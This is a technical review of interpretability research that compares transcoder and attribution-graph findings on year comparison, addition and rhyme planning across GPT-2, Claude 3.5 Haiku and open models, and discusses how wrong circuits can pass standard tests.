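Goodfire ran its replication on GPT-2 small, using a task that other researchers had already studied in that model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that certain MLP neurons together favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also analysed this circuit, using an earlier kind of transcoder.

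Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers picked the features with the largest effects on the ten leading answers. Then they varied the starting year from one prompt to the next and measured how strongly each feature directly raised or lowered every possible answer. These are some of the features they describe:

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Answers it favours |
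|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd numbers | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Mostly those ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

None of these features compares years as generally as the 2023 neurons do. Feature 425104 depends little on the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Features 461858 and 349410 depend on the starting year, but only within a narrow range. Feature 402486 favours low answers, which doesn't help with this task, and the parity feature, 399423, seems irrelevant. In ordinary text, the parity feature responds before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

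Since both studies used GPT-2 small, differences between models can't explain the contrast. But Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, which favours features that are active for the year 11. There may be many similar features for other years, such as one for starting years 6 to 14 and another for 15 to 23, which could together produce the general behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from several prompts might remove irrelevant features and give a cleaner circuit, closer to the one they found.

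The narrow ranges may also depend on how Goodfire measured them. On the war prompts, feature 349410 contributes only when the starting year is 11, but in other text it is active before many numbers under 30, regardless of the earlier number. The measurements cover only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through other features. Goodfire also cautions that a technique developed for ordinary transformers may not suit cross-layer transcoders. The results therefore don't show that the 2023 account was wrong, only that the same behaviour can look like a general comparison or a collection of special cases, depending on the units used to describe it.

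### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar collection of special cases in Haiku's arithmetic. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", their graph has one pathway for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. A feature on the last-digit pathway responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. They call this a lookup-table feature because it links a specific combination of inputs to a result. The other pathways narrow the answer to the low nineties, which combined with the last digit gives 95.

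There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Before its activation threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from the first number and one from the second:

f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + constant

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step, and it uses features for particular combinations as an intermediate step.

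Interventions on Haiku were mostly consistent with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the answer and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had reached a related conclusion by studying neurons in other models. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary of that work, language models add numbers with a "bag of heuristics", combining many partial rules about the inputs and the result to produce the answer. These rules match several types of feature in Haiku. Lookup-table features are a further type, which appears to result from the design of both the model and the transcoder.

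Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe something that looks quite different. They started from the way models represent numbers and found a helix, which combines a direction for a number's size with several circles. On a circle with ten positions, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Adding the two angles gives position 15, which is the same as position 5, the last digit of the answer. A model can add angles with trigonometric identities such as

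cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

They also found circles with 2, 5 and 100 positions. Keeping only these circles and the size direction preserved much of the models' ability to add.

Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary. Some of Haiku's features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with periodic waves, and the separate pathways for size and last digit fit the helix fairly well. But features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95 have no such periodic description. In the joint report, however, Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover the helix and show lookup tables instead, though they don't name the model behind those graphs.

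Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark studied Haiku. Haiku may add numbers differently from the models they used, so neither study can confirm or refute the account of its arithmetic. Researchers would have to apply all three methods to one model to find out whether the findings differ because of the methods.

### How a circle becomes a list

A transcoder's training could hide a helix even if the model uses one. For example, the ten points on the circle for last digits lie in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to describe any of them, but both coordinates are nonzero for most digits. A transcoder can instead learn ten features, one for each digit, with only one active at a time. The active feature's output vector points to the right place on the circle, so the ten features reproduce the model's activations as accurately as the two coordinates do. Because training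 penalises active features, it favours the ten digit features.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "shattering" a geometric structure. The objective rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the shape. In the invented example, some of the shape survives, since the output vectors for 6 and 7 are still only 36 degrees apart. But a graph shows the two as unrelated nodes, so a researcher would have to compare the vectors to notice the circle.

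The same pressure can split an ordinary concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger.

This makes it hard to infer an algorithm from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but a general method for addition has to work for every pair of numbers, and a different pair may activate different features. The trigonometric account came from looking for structure shared by many related prompts.

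For addition, Ameisen and colleagues went beyond single prompts. They recorded the features active on all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the connections between them. The connections showed a more general version of the pattern for 36 + 59. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from both the "6 + 9" and the "7 + 8" features. Few other tasks have such a complete list of possible inputs. Even here, the researchers mislabelled some features when they worked from examples of ordinary text. They took the "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 often came next in those examples.

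### Are transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

In 2025, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Circuit Tracing*, distinguished two ways a transcoder's description of a model can fail. A failure of simplicity makes the mechanism harder to understand. For example, a list of ten digits is an awkward description of a circle, though it can still be accurate. A failure of mechanistic faithfulness is more serious, because the transcoder produces the right output through a different mechanism from the model's.

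Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows the second kind of failure in a very small model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. A transcoder trained on this model normally learns the right solution, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values at each position in the list. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that produced the whole answer for this input, because activating one feature incurred a smaller training penalty than activating three. The model itself computes the answer for this input in the same way as for any other. In this example, Olah could remove the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. He describes the work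 as very preliminary.

Cross-layer transcoders can take another kind of shortcut because their features write to several layers. Suppose that at the word "Copenhagen", an early layer adds a representation of Denmark, and a later layer reads it and adds a representation of Scandinavia. A Copenhagen feature can learn to supply both representations. The graph will then show Copenhagen leading directly to Scandinavia, although the model derives Scandinavia from Denmark.

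*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a toy model that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The paper also argues that widely used sparsity penalties encourage the change. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* shows how this can happen. For each active feature, it is proportional to

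tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. For small activations, the single feature therefore costs about half as much. For large ones, each active feature costs nearly the same however much it writes, so the saving is even greater.

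The incentive to learn a shortcut is limited because the shortcut still has to give the right output. If the later step also depends on other information, a Copenhagen feature that always skipped ahead would often be wrong, and the transcoder would need extra features for each combination of conditions. The incentive remains for combinations that are common in the training text. A replacement that skips a step but gives the same output as the model on every input may be enough for predicting behaviour. But researchers also use these graphs to find out whether a model takes an intermediate step, and a graph that omits a step the model takes would mislead them.

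Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk when they introduced the method. On an analogy about countries and their capitals, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1. They noted that if the reinforcement also happens in the model, the simpler cross-layer graph is unfaithful. They also compared the effects of changing features in the original model and in the local replacement model behind a graph. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

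The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they disagree, at least one graph is misleading, but it could be either, since a per-layer transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the model doesn't use. The replacement score can't identify which one is misleading, because shorter paths pass through fewer errors, so a transcoder may score higher by skipping real steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but part of that advantage could come from skipped steps.

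If a graph such as the one for Dallas comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a direct path to Austin could reflect a fact the model has memorised or a step the transcoder has left out. In the second case, a Dallas feature would be supplying information that the model itself gets from its Texas features, and attention would carry that information to the end of the prompt. Suppressing the Texas features in the model, without amplifying those of another state, would help to distinguish the two cases, because the model should still favour "Austin" if it has memorised the link.

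## Do open models plan rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku was reported to?

A language model writing rhyming verse could improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or plan, picking a word in advance and writing the line towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but found evidence of planning in their attribution graphs. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results.

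### "Rabbit" at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features at the word "it" activate features for the rhyme, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model has written any of the second line. Just before the model writes "rabbit", the "rabbit" features help activate separate "say rabbit" features.

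To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened on one token at a time and measured the probability that the line would end with a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme.

The planned word also seems to shape the words that lead up to it. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended in "habit" and had no comparison.

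In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, without injection, the model followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "Whose responses were never flawed". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", which suits the new word but no longer rhymes. One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the researchers may have counted some near misses as successes.

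The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems, or Haiku doesn't always plan. They present their case studies as proof only that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that the original paper reports no steering strength for the poetry experiments and no baseline probabilities, so anyone repeating the work has to guess how strongly to steer.

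### Planning forwards and backwards in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning). Second, that representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Predicting a future word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next either way, so this would not be backward planning.

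One study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. The simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant", so a model needs some idea of the noun to choose the article. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

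In the larger models' graphs, features for the planned noun fed into features for the article. Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed otherwise. These effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen stopped the noun features from acting through other features, so the noun features work largely through those features rather than by directly raising the score of "an". This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over one word.

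A larger Qwen model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models was asked for a second line. The largest of the five rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs mostly showed a different mechanism from the one reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line. It then copies over features for the rhyme sound and uses them to choose a word.

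Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models toward a different rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme sound at 7 times their usual strength. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, up to about 40% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme. This is a moderate success given how often these models rhyme at all, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

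The models did not clearly meet the condition for backward planning. If steering makes a model prepare for the new rhyme, the words it generates under steering should lead to that rhyme more easily than the words it generates normally. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of the second line and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. Without steering, the model usually produced the original rhyme, even when completing the line generated under steering.

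The larger models showed some signs of planning over short distances. A few of the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". In simple stories, steering with such features sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, more often in the larger models. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on the steering strength.

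### Three claims, seven combinations

Jacopin divides the Haiku result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the line is written. The first claim could also be true of a model that improvises, because the one effective position might be just before the rhyme, so only the two claims about the newline are evidence for planning.

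He tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. He could not make attribution graphs with them, so he searched instead for features whose output vectors most raised the scores of words that rhymed with one another. This method finds features that make the model say a word, but it would miss a feature that represents a planned word without directly promoting it.

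A typical prompt has three complete lines and most of a fourth. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around", trying eight strengths at every token. The table gives the injected word's highest probability for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme.

| Model | Transcoder features | Rhyme in the prompt | Without steering | Highest with steering |
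|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 0.00000005 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 0.000001 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000002 | 0.0000008 |

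In each of the seven combinations, steering worked at only one position. This was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, in six combinations and one token earlier in the other. Steering at newlines had no effect. But only in the first two combinations did steering change the probability enough to affect what the model would normally write.

Jacopin also reanalysed earlier runs in Gemma and Llama, which covered 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature at a single steering strength. In 247 of those pairs, steering raised the injected word's probability to more than ten times the typical level for that run. In all 247, the effect was strongest at the last token.

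### Would any feature do the same?

A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper objected that this pattern might have nothing to do with rhyme. Adding a vector that promotes a word just before the model predicts the next token will raise that word's probability. Adding it earlier has a weaker effect because the signal has to pass through attention to reach the prediction.

Jacopin checked this for the three combinations with the largest effects by replacing the injected feature with ten random features and then with ten random directions of the same length. All ten random features raised the probability of their own top word at the last token in Gemma, as did nine in Llama and six in the Qwen model. The location of the effect therefore shows where steering has the most influence, but it is weak evidence of when the model chooses its rhyme.

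The size of the effect was more specific to the chosen features. No random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003, while the chosen features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In the Qwen model, the chosen feature did only four times better than the best random one, and Jacopin doesn't count that result as evidence of steering specific to the rhyme. The large effect disappeared when he gave Gemma random weights or shuffled its trained ones.

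He then searched for a plan directly by classifying every feature active at the newlines, at some tokens in the middle of lines, and at the last token. He counted a feature as plan-like if its output vectors pointed to the coming rhyme. In Gemma, none of the features at the newlines were plan-like, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. He writes that the rate at the newline never exceeded the rate elsewhere, but his table shows slightly higher rates at the newline in three of the five Qwen combinations. The largest of these differences is 0.76% against 0.69%, which is still little evidence of a plan.

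This search used one prompt per combination. It also showed that the features Jacopin had been suppressing were inactive at the last token in every combination. Suppressing them there removed nothing the model was using, and instead added a vector pointing away from the original rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had suppressed active features in Haiku, so Jacopin's experiments never reproduced that part of their test.

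### Steering before the model writes the line

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran another test that was much closer to the Haiku experiment. The prompt ended at the newline after the third line, and the model had to write the whole fourth line. He steered the model at that newline and collected 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison.

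In Gemma, with the smaller of two transcoders, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it never came first without steering. The rhyme hardly changed, as in the typical line "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". In Llama, the injected word came first in 470 of 540 samples, again with almost no effect on the rhyme. It came first about half the time with Gemma's larger transcoder, and only once in 180 samples in Qwen3-0.6B.

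In the main Gemma test, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 out of 720 without steering to 38 with it, but some of these lines repeated "around". When Jacopin excluded lines that contained the word before the final position, 20 remained without steering and 4 with it. He decided on this recount after seeing the data and calls it exploratory, but even the original steered count, about 5%, is far below the 70% reported for Haiku.

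These results suggest that the features Jacopin injected are a different kind of feature from Haiku's "green" feature. A "say around" feature makes the model say "around" at once, while Haiku's "green" feature seems to represent the word without making the model say it immediately, since the lines Haiku writes when the feature is injected end with "green" and don't begin with it. A null result with Jacopin's features therefore can't show that Gemma lacks features like Haiku's.

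His last experiment avoids this problem because it uses activation patching and no features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. He replaced Gemma's activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from the other poem. Of 1,260 lines written after the replacement, 11 had the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. The difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

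The activations at the newline differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it to choose the rhyme. This is the clearest evidence against a plan at the newline in this model. However, the experiment left the last word of the third line in the prompt, and the model can attend to that word directly at any point while writing the fourth line, so the result doesn't show when the model chooses a rhyme.

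### A correction, and a result that isn't a refutation

In an earlier paper from 2026, Jacopin described a similar steering experiment on Gemma and Llama as a replication of the Haiku result. He now points out that steering in that experiment also worked at the last token, so it supported the claim that steering works at a single position, but not that this position is the newline. The earlier paper also reported rhyme features active at the last token in Gemma, with activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. However, his code had taken the transcoder's input from after the MLP layer instead of before it. With the right input, all three activations were exactly zero. The steering results didn't depend on this step.

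Small choices also had large effects. In one Qwen combination, injecting the feature most typical of the rhyme group made the target word 3.5 times as probable, while injecting the feature closest to the target word itself made it 33,860 times as probable. In two other combinations, the feature for the whole group worked better. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. Testing only one feature at one strength could therefore have made the method look very weak or very strong.

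Jacopin says he does not apply the word "refute" to anything in his paper. He describes the newline site and the newline plan as "not recovered" in small models with the available transcoders. An earlier version presented improvisation as a finding, but reviewers persuaded him that he had only inferred it from failing to find a plan. He also says his results are not evidence about Haiku.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already tried the carrot prompt on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for sparse autoencoder features that promoted "habit" before the model reached that word. Suppressing the feature early also had to remove "habit" from the line and change both the next word and at least one word after it. No feature met both conditions. The features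 that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final step, and the researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised.

Their conditions are strict enough to exclude a plan that left the next word unchanged and affected only later ones, or a plan in features that don't directly promote "habit". The same method did find planning when the model wrote code. In one program, the model had to sort pairs of values by their second element. Features for the "1" that would select this element were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule. So even a small model that doesn't seem to plan this rhyme can plan a few tokens ahead on another task.

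### A newline signal in larger models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found clearer effects with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added a vector to the residual stream at a single token:

v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

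The averages come from 85 first lines for each rhyme. In every model, adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line. Adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed the result for Gemma 3 27B. They tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. The probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and in each of the three model families this signal was strongest in the largest model.

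To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations at one position from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". These are their results for some of the models, with all layers patched at once:

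| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, then lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the newline gained it. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying the changed information through only these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's whole activation at the best single layer. The results come from five pairs of prompts and varied considerably between them, but a separate steering experiment supported the same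 conclusion.

A probe could read rhyme information at the newline in all four sizes of Gemma 3, but patching the newline changed the rhyme only in the largest. The smaller models apparently did not use the information there, so relying on decoding alone would be misleading.

### Looking back or writing ahead?

Changing the second line's rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line doesn't by itself show that a model plans. Suppose a model improvises, attending back to the word "fright" only when producing the rhyme. If researchers have replaced the representation of "fright" with that of "fear", the model will use "fear" instead and may write "appear". The mechanism Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen works in much the same way, because the model attends back to the first line when it is already near the end of the second.

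The newline in Gemma 3 27B might likewise hold a copy of the rhyme sound for later use, without holding a word that the model has chosen. Ma and Rui found that the newline controls the rhyme, as in Haiku, but they have not shown that it holds a candidate such as "rabbit". Their prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line (for instance, "and hoped that"), so the experiment could not test whether the model chooses those words to prepare for the rhyme.

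The stronger evidence that open models plan rhymes comes from the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed both the first line and the last word, and asked the models to complete the rest. If the remaining words had been written to lead to a rhyme in "-ight", the model should still choose such a word more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

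On this evidence, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen, who also tested small models, saw little planning over more than a few words. A difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, where the model could still look up a rhyme, so the words of the second line had less influence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes even a slight influence from the second line's words visible.

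Open models may also differ from Haiku in how far ahead they plan. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but the model could have started preparing for "light" only after writing "Soaring above". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads, L30H3 and L31H15, that carry rhyme information into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the predicted words mainly towards the end of the second line. This fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen models. In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the planned rhyme influenced the structure of the whole line.

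### Scale, transcoders or method?

The larger open models look more like Haiku, but scale can't be the only explanation. Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, but patching the newline in Llama did almost nothing, while steering at the newline worked in Gemma 2 9B. Something about the Gemma models' design or training must matter too. Gemma splits a comma and a following newline into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one, though neither study shows that this causes the difference. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is hundreds of times larger than the models he tested, but Anthropic hasn't published the model's size.

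Weak transcoders could explain why Jacopin found no planned-word features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, at least ten times as many as any of his, and still revealed such features in only half the poems. Transcoder quality also affects steering. With the same Qwen model and the same rhyme, steering increased the target word's probability by at most 33,860-fold with one transcoder and 5.4-fold with another. Jacopin attributes the differences across all seven combinations to the transcoders, but his Gemma and Llama transcoders came from a different developer from the Qwen ones, so most of that comparison can't separate the transcoder's effect from the model's.

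But a poor transcoder can't explain the patching results, because the patching didn't rely on features. Jacopin replaced everything at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, and Ma and Rui did the same in models with up to 70 billion parameters. If those models had stored the rhyme only at the newline, patching should have changed the rhyme. They might still keep a copy there that patching doesn't reveal, because they can fall back on the original word. Replacing both the word and the newline, then restoring only the newline, would test for this.

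Differences in method matter most for the comparison with Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced the last word back to the features behind it, while Jacopin started from features that promote rhyming words. In their main experiments, Maar and colleagues steered towards a whole family of rhymes rather than a particular word. Haiku is also a chat model, whereas Jacopin used models trained only to predict text. Maar and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions tended to strengthen the signs of planning.

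None of these experiments contradicts the account of Haiku. Researchers have not reproduced the newline mechanism in the smaller models or in the larger Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, they have reproduced its location but not its planned-word features. Jacopin asks which is the smallest model that shows the whole result, including those features. Gemma 3 27B is an obvious place to look, and an attribution graph for one of its couplets could show whether the newline represents only the sound of a rhyme or also words like "rabbit".

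## Could a wrong circuit pass the same tests?

Researchers usually accept a circuit once it reproduces the model's behaviour and interventions on its parts change the output as expected. Nobody knows the complete correct circuits in GPT-2 small, so it is hard to judge from that model how often a wrong circuit would also pass these tests. Some researchers therefore use networks small enough to search completely, networks with random weights, and networks built from a known program.

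### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One way checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Explaining the network requires identifying which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

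The researchers ran every possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading splits each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and is valid if every neuron's value follows from the values in the layer before. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543.

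They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. They tested each candidate by activation patching, checking whether the output always matched the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network.

These counts overstate the disagreement. One of the 85 circuits is the whole network, so some of the others are just smaller versions of it. Some readings are also nearly equivalent. In one explanation of another XOR network in the paper, a neuron computes "both inputs are 1". In a second explanation, the same neuron computes "not both", and the next gate is adjusted to match. But some of the differences are real. Either of two neurons in that network can be read as computing "at least one input is 1", and both readings pass the test. Méloux and colleagues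 found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred simpler circuits.

The number of valid circuit readings grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, which might also reduce the number, but they are vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues don't claim to have shown the same problem in language models, though they think anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should explain why.

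*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. Components A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the two together, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

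If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B still predicts 0, so this intervention shows that the circuit is wrong. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also detect the error. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

That paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested so many small regions that some were bound to look significant by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

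*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks. Researchers should apply their whole method to a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights, and see whether they still get an explanation. If they do this with B randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

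With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper's experiments apply this to probes, not circuits. Probes trained on any layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But so could probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and probes on the trained model didn't do significantly better than these at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe that does better than chance doesn't show that the model has computed anything.

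The equivalent test for circuits would be to run the same search on randomised networks and compare the faithfulness of the results. The paper proposes this but doesn't try it. It cites findings that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from random transformers, and that some causal methods can find algorithms in random networks. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Unlike the dead salmon, though, those networks had something to explain, since a network that computes a gate must do it somehow.

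Comparing a model with a random-weight version is a fairly weak test, because random weights destroy almost everything the model has learned. In Jacopin's rhyme experiments, the large steering effect disappeared when Gemma had random weights, but that doesn't show that the effect reflects planning. Researchers can test narrower questions by randomising a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

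### New samples, different circuits

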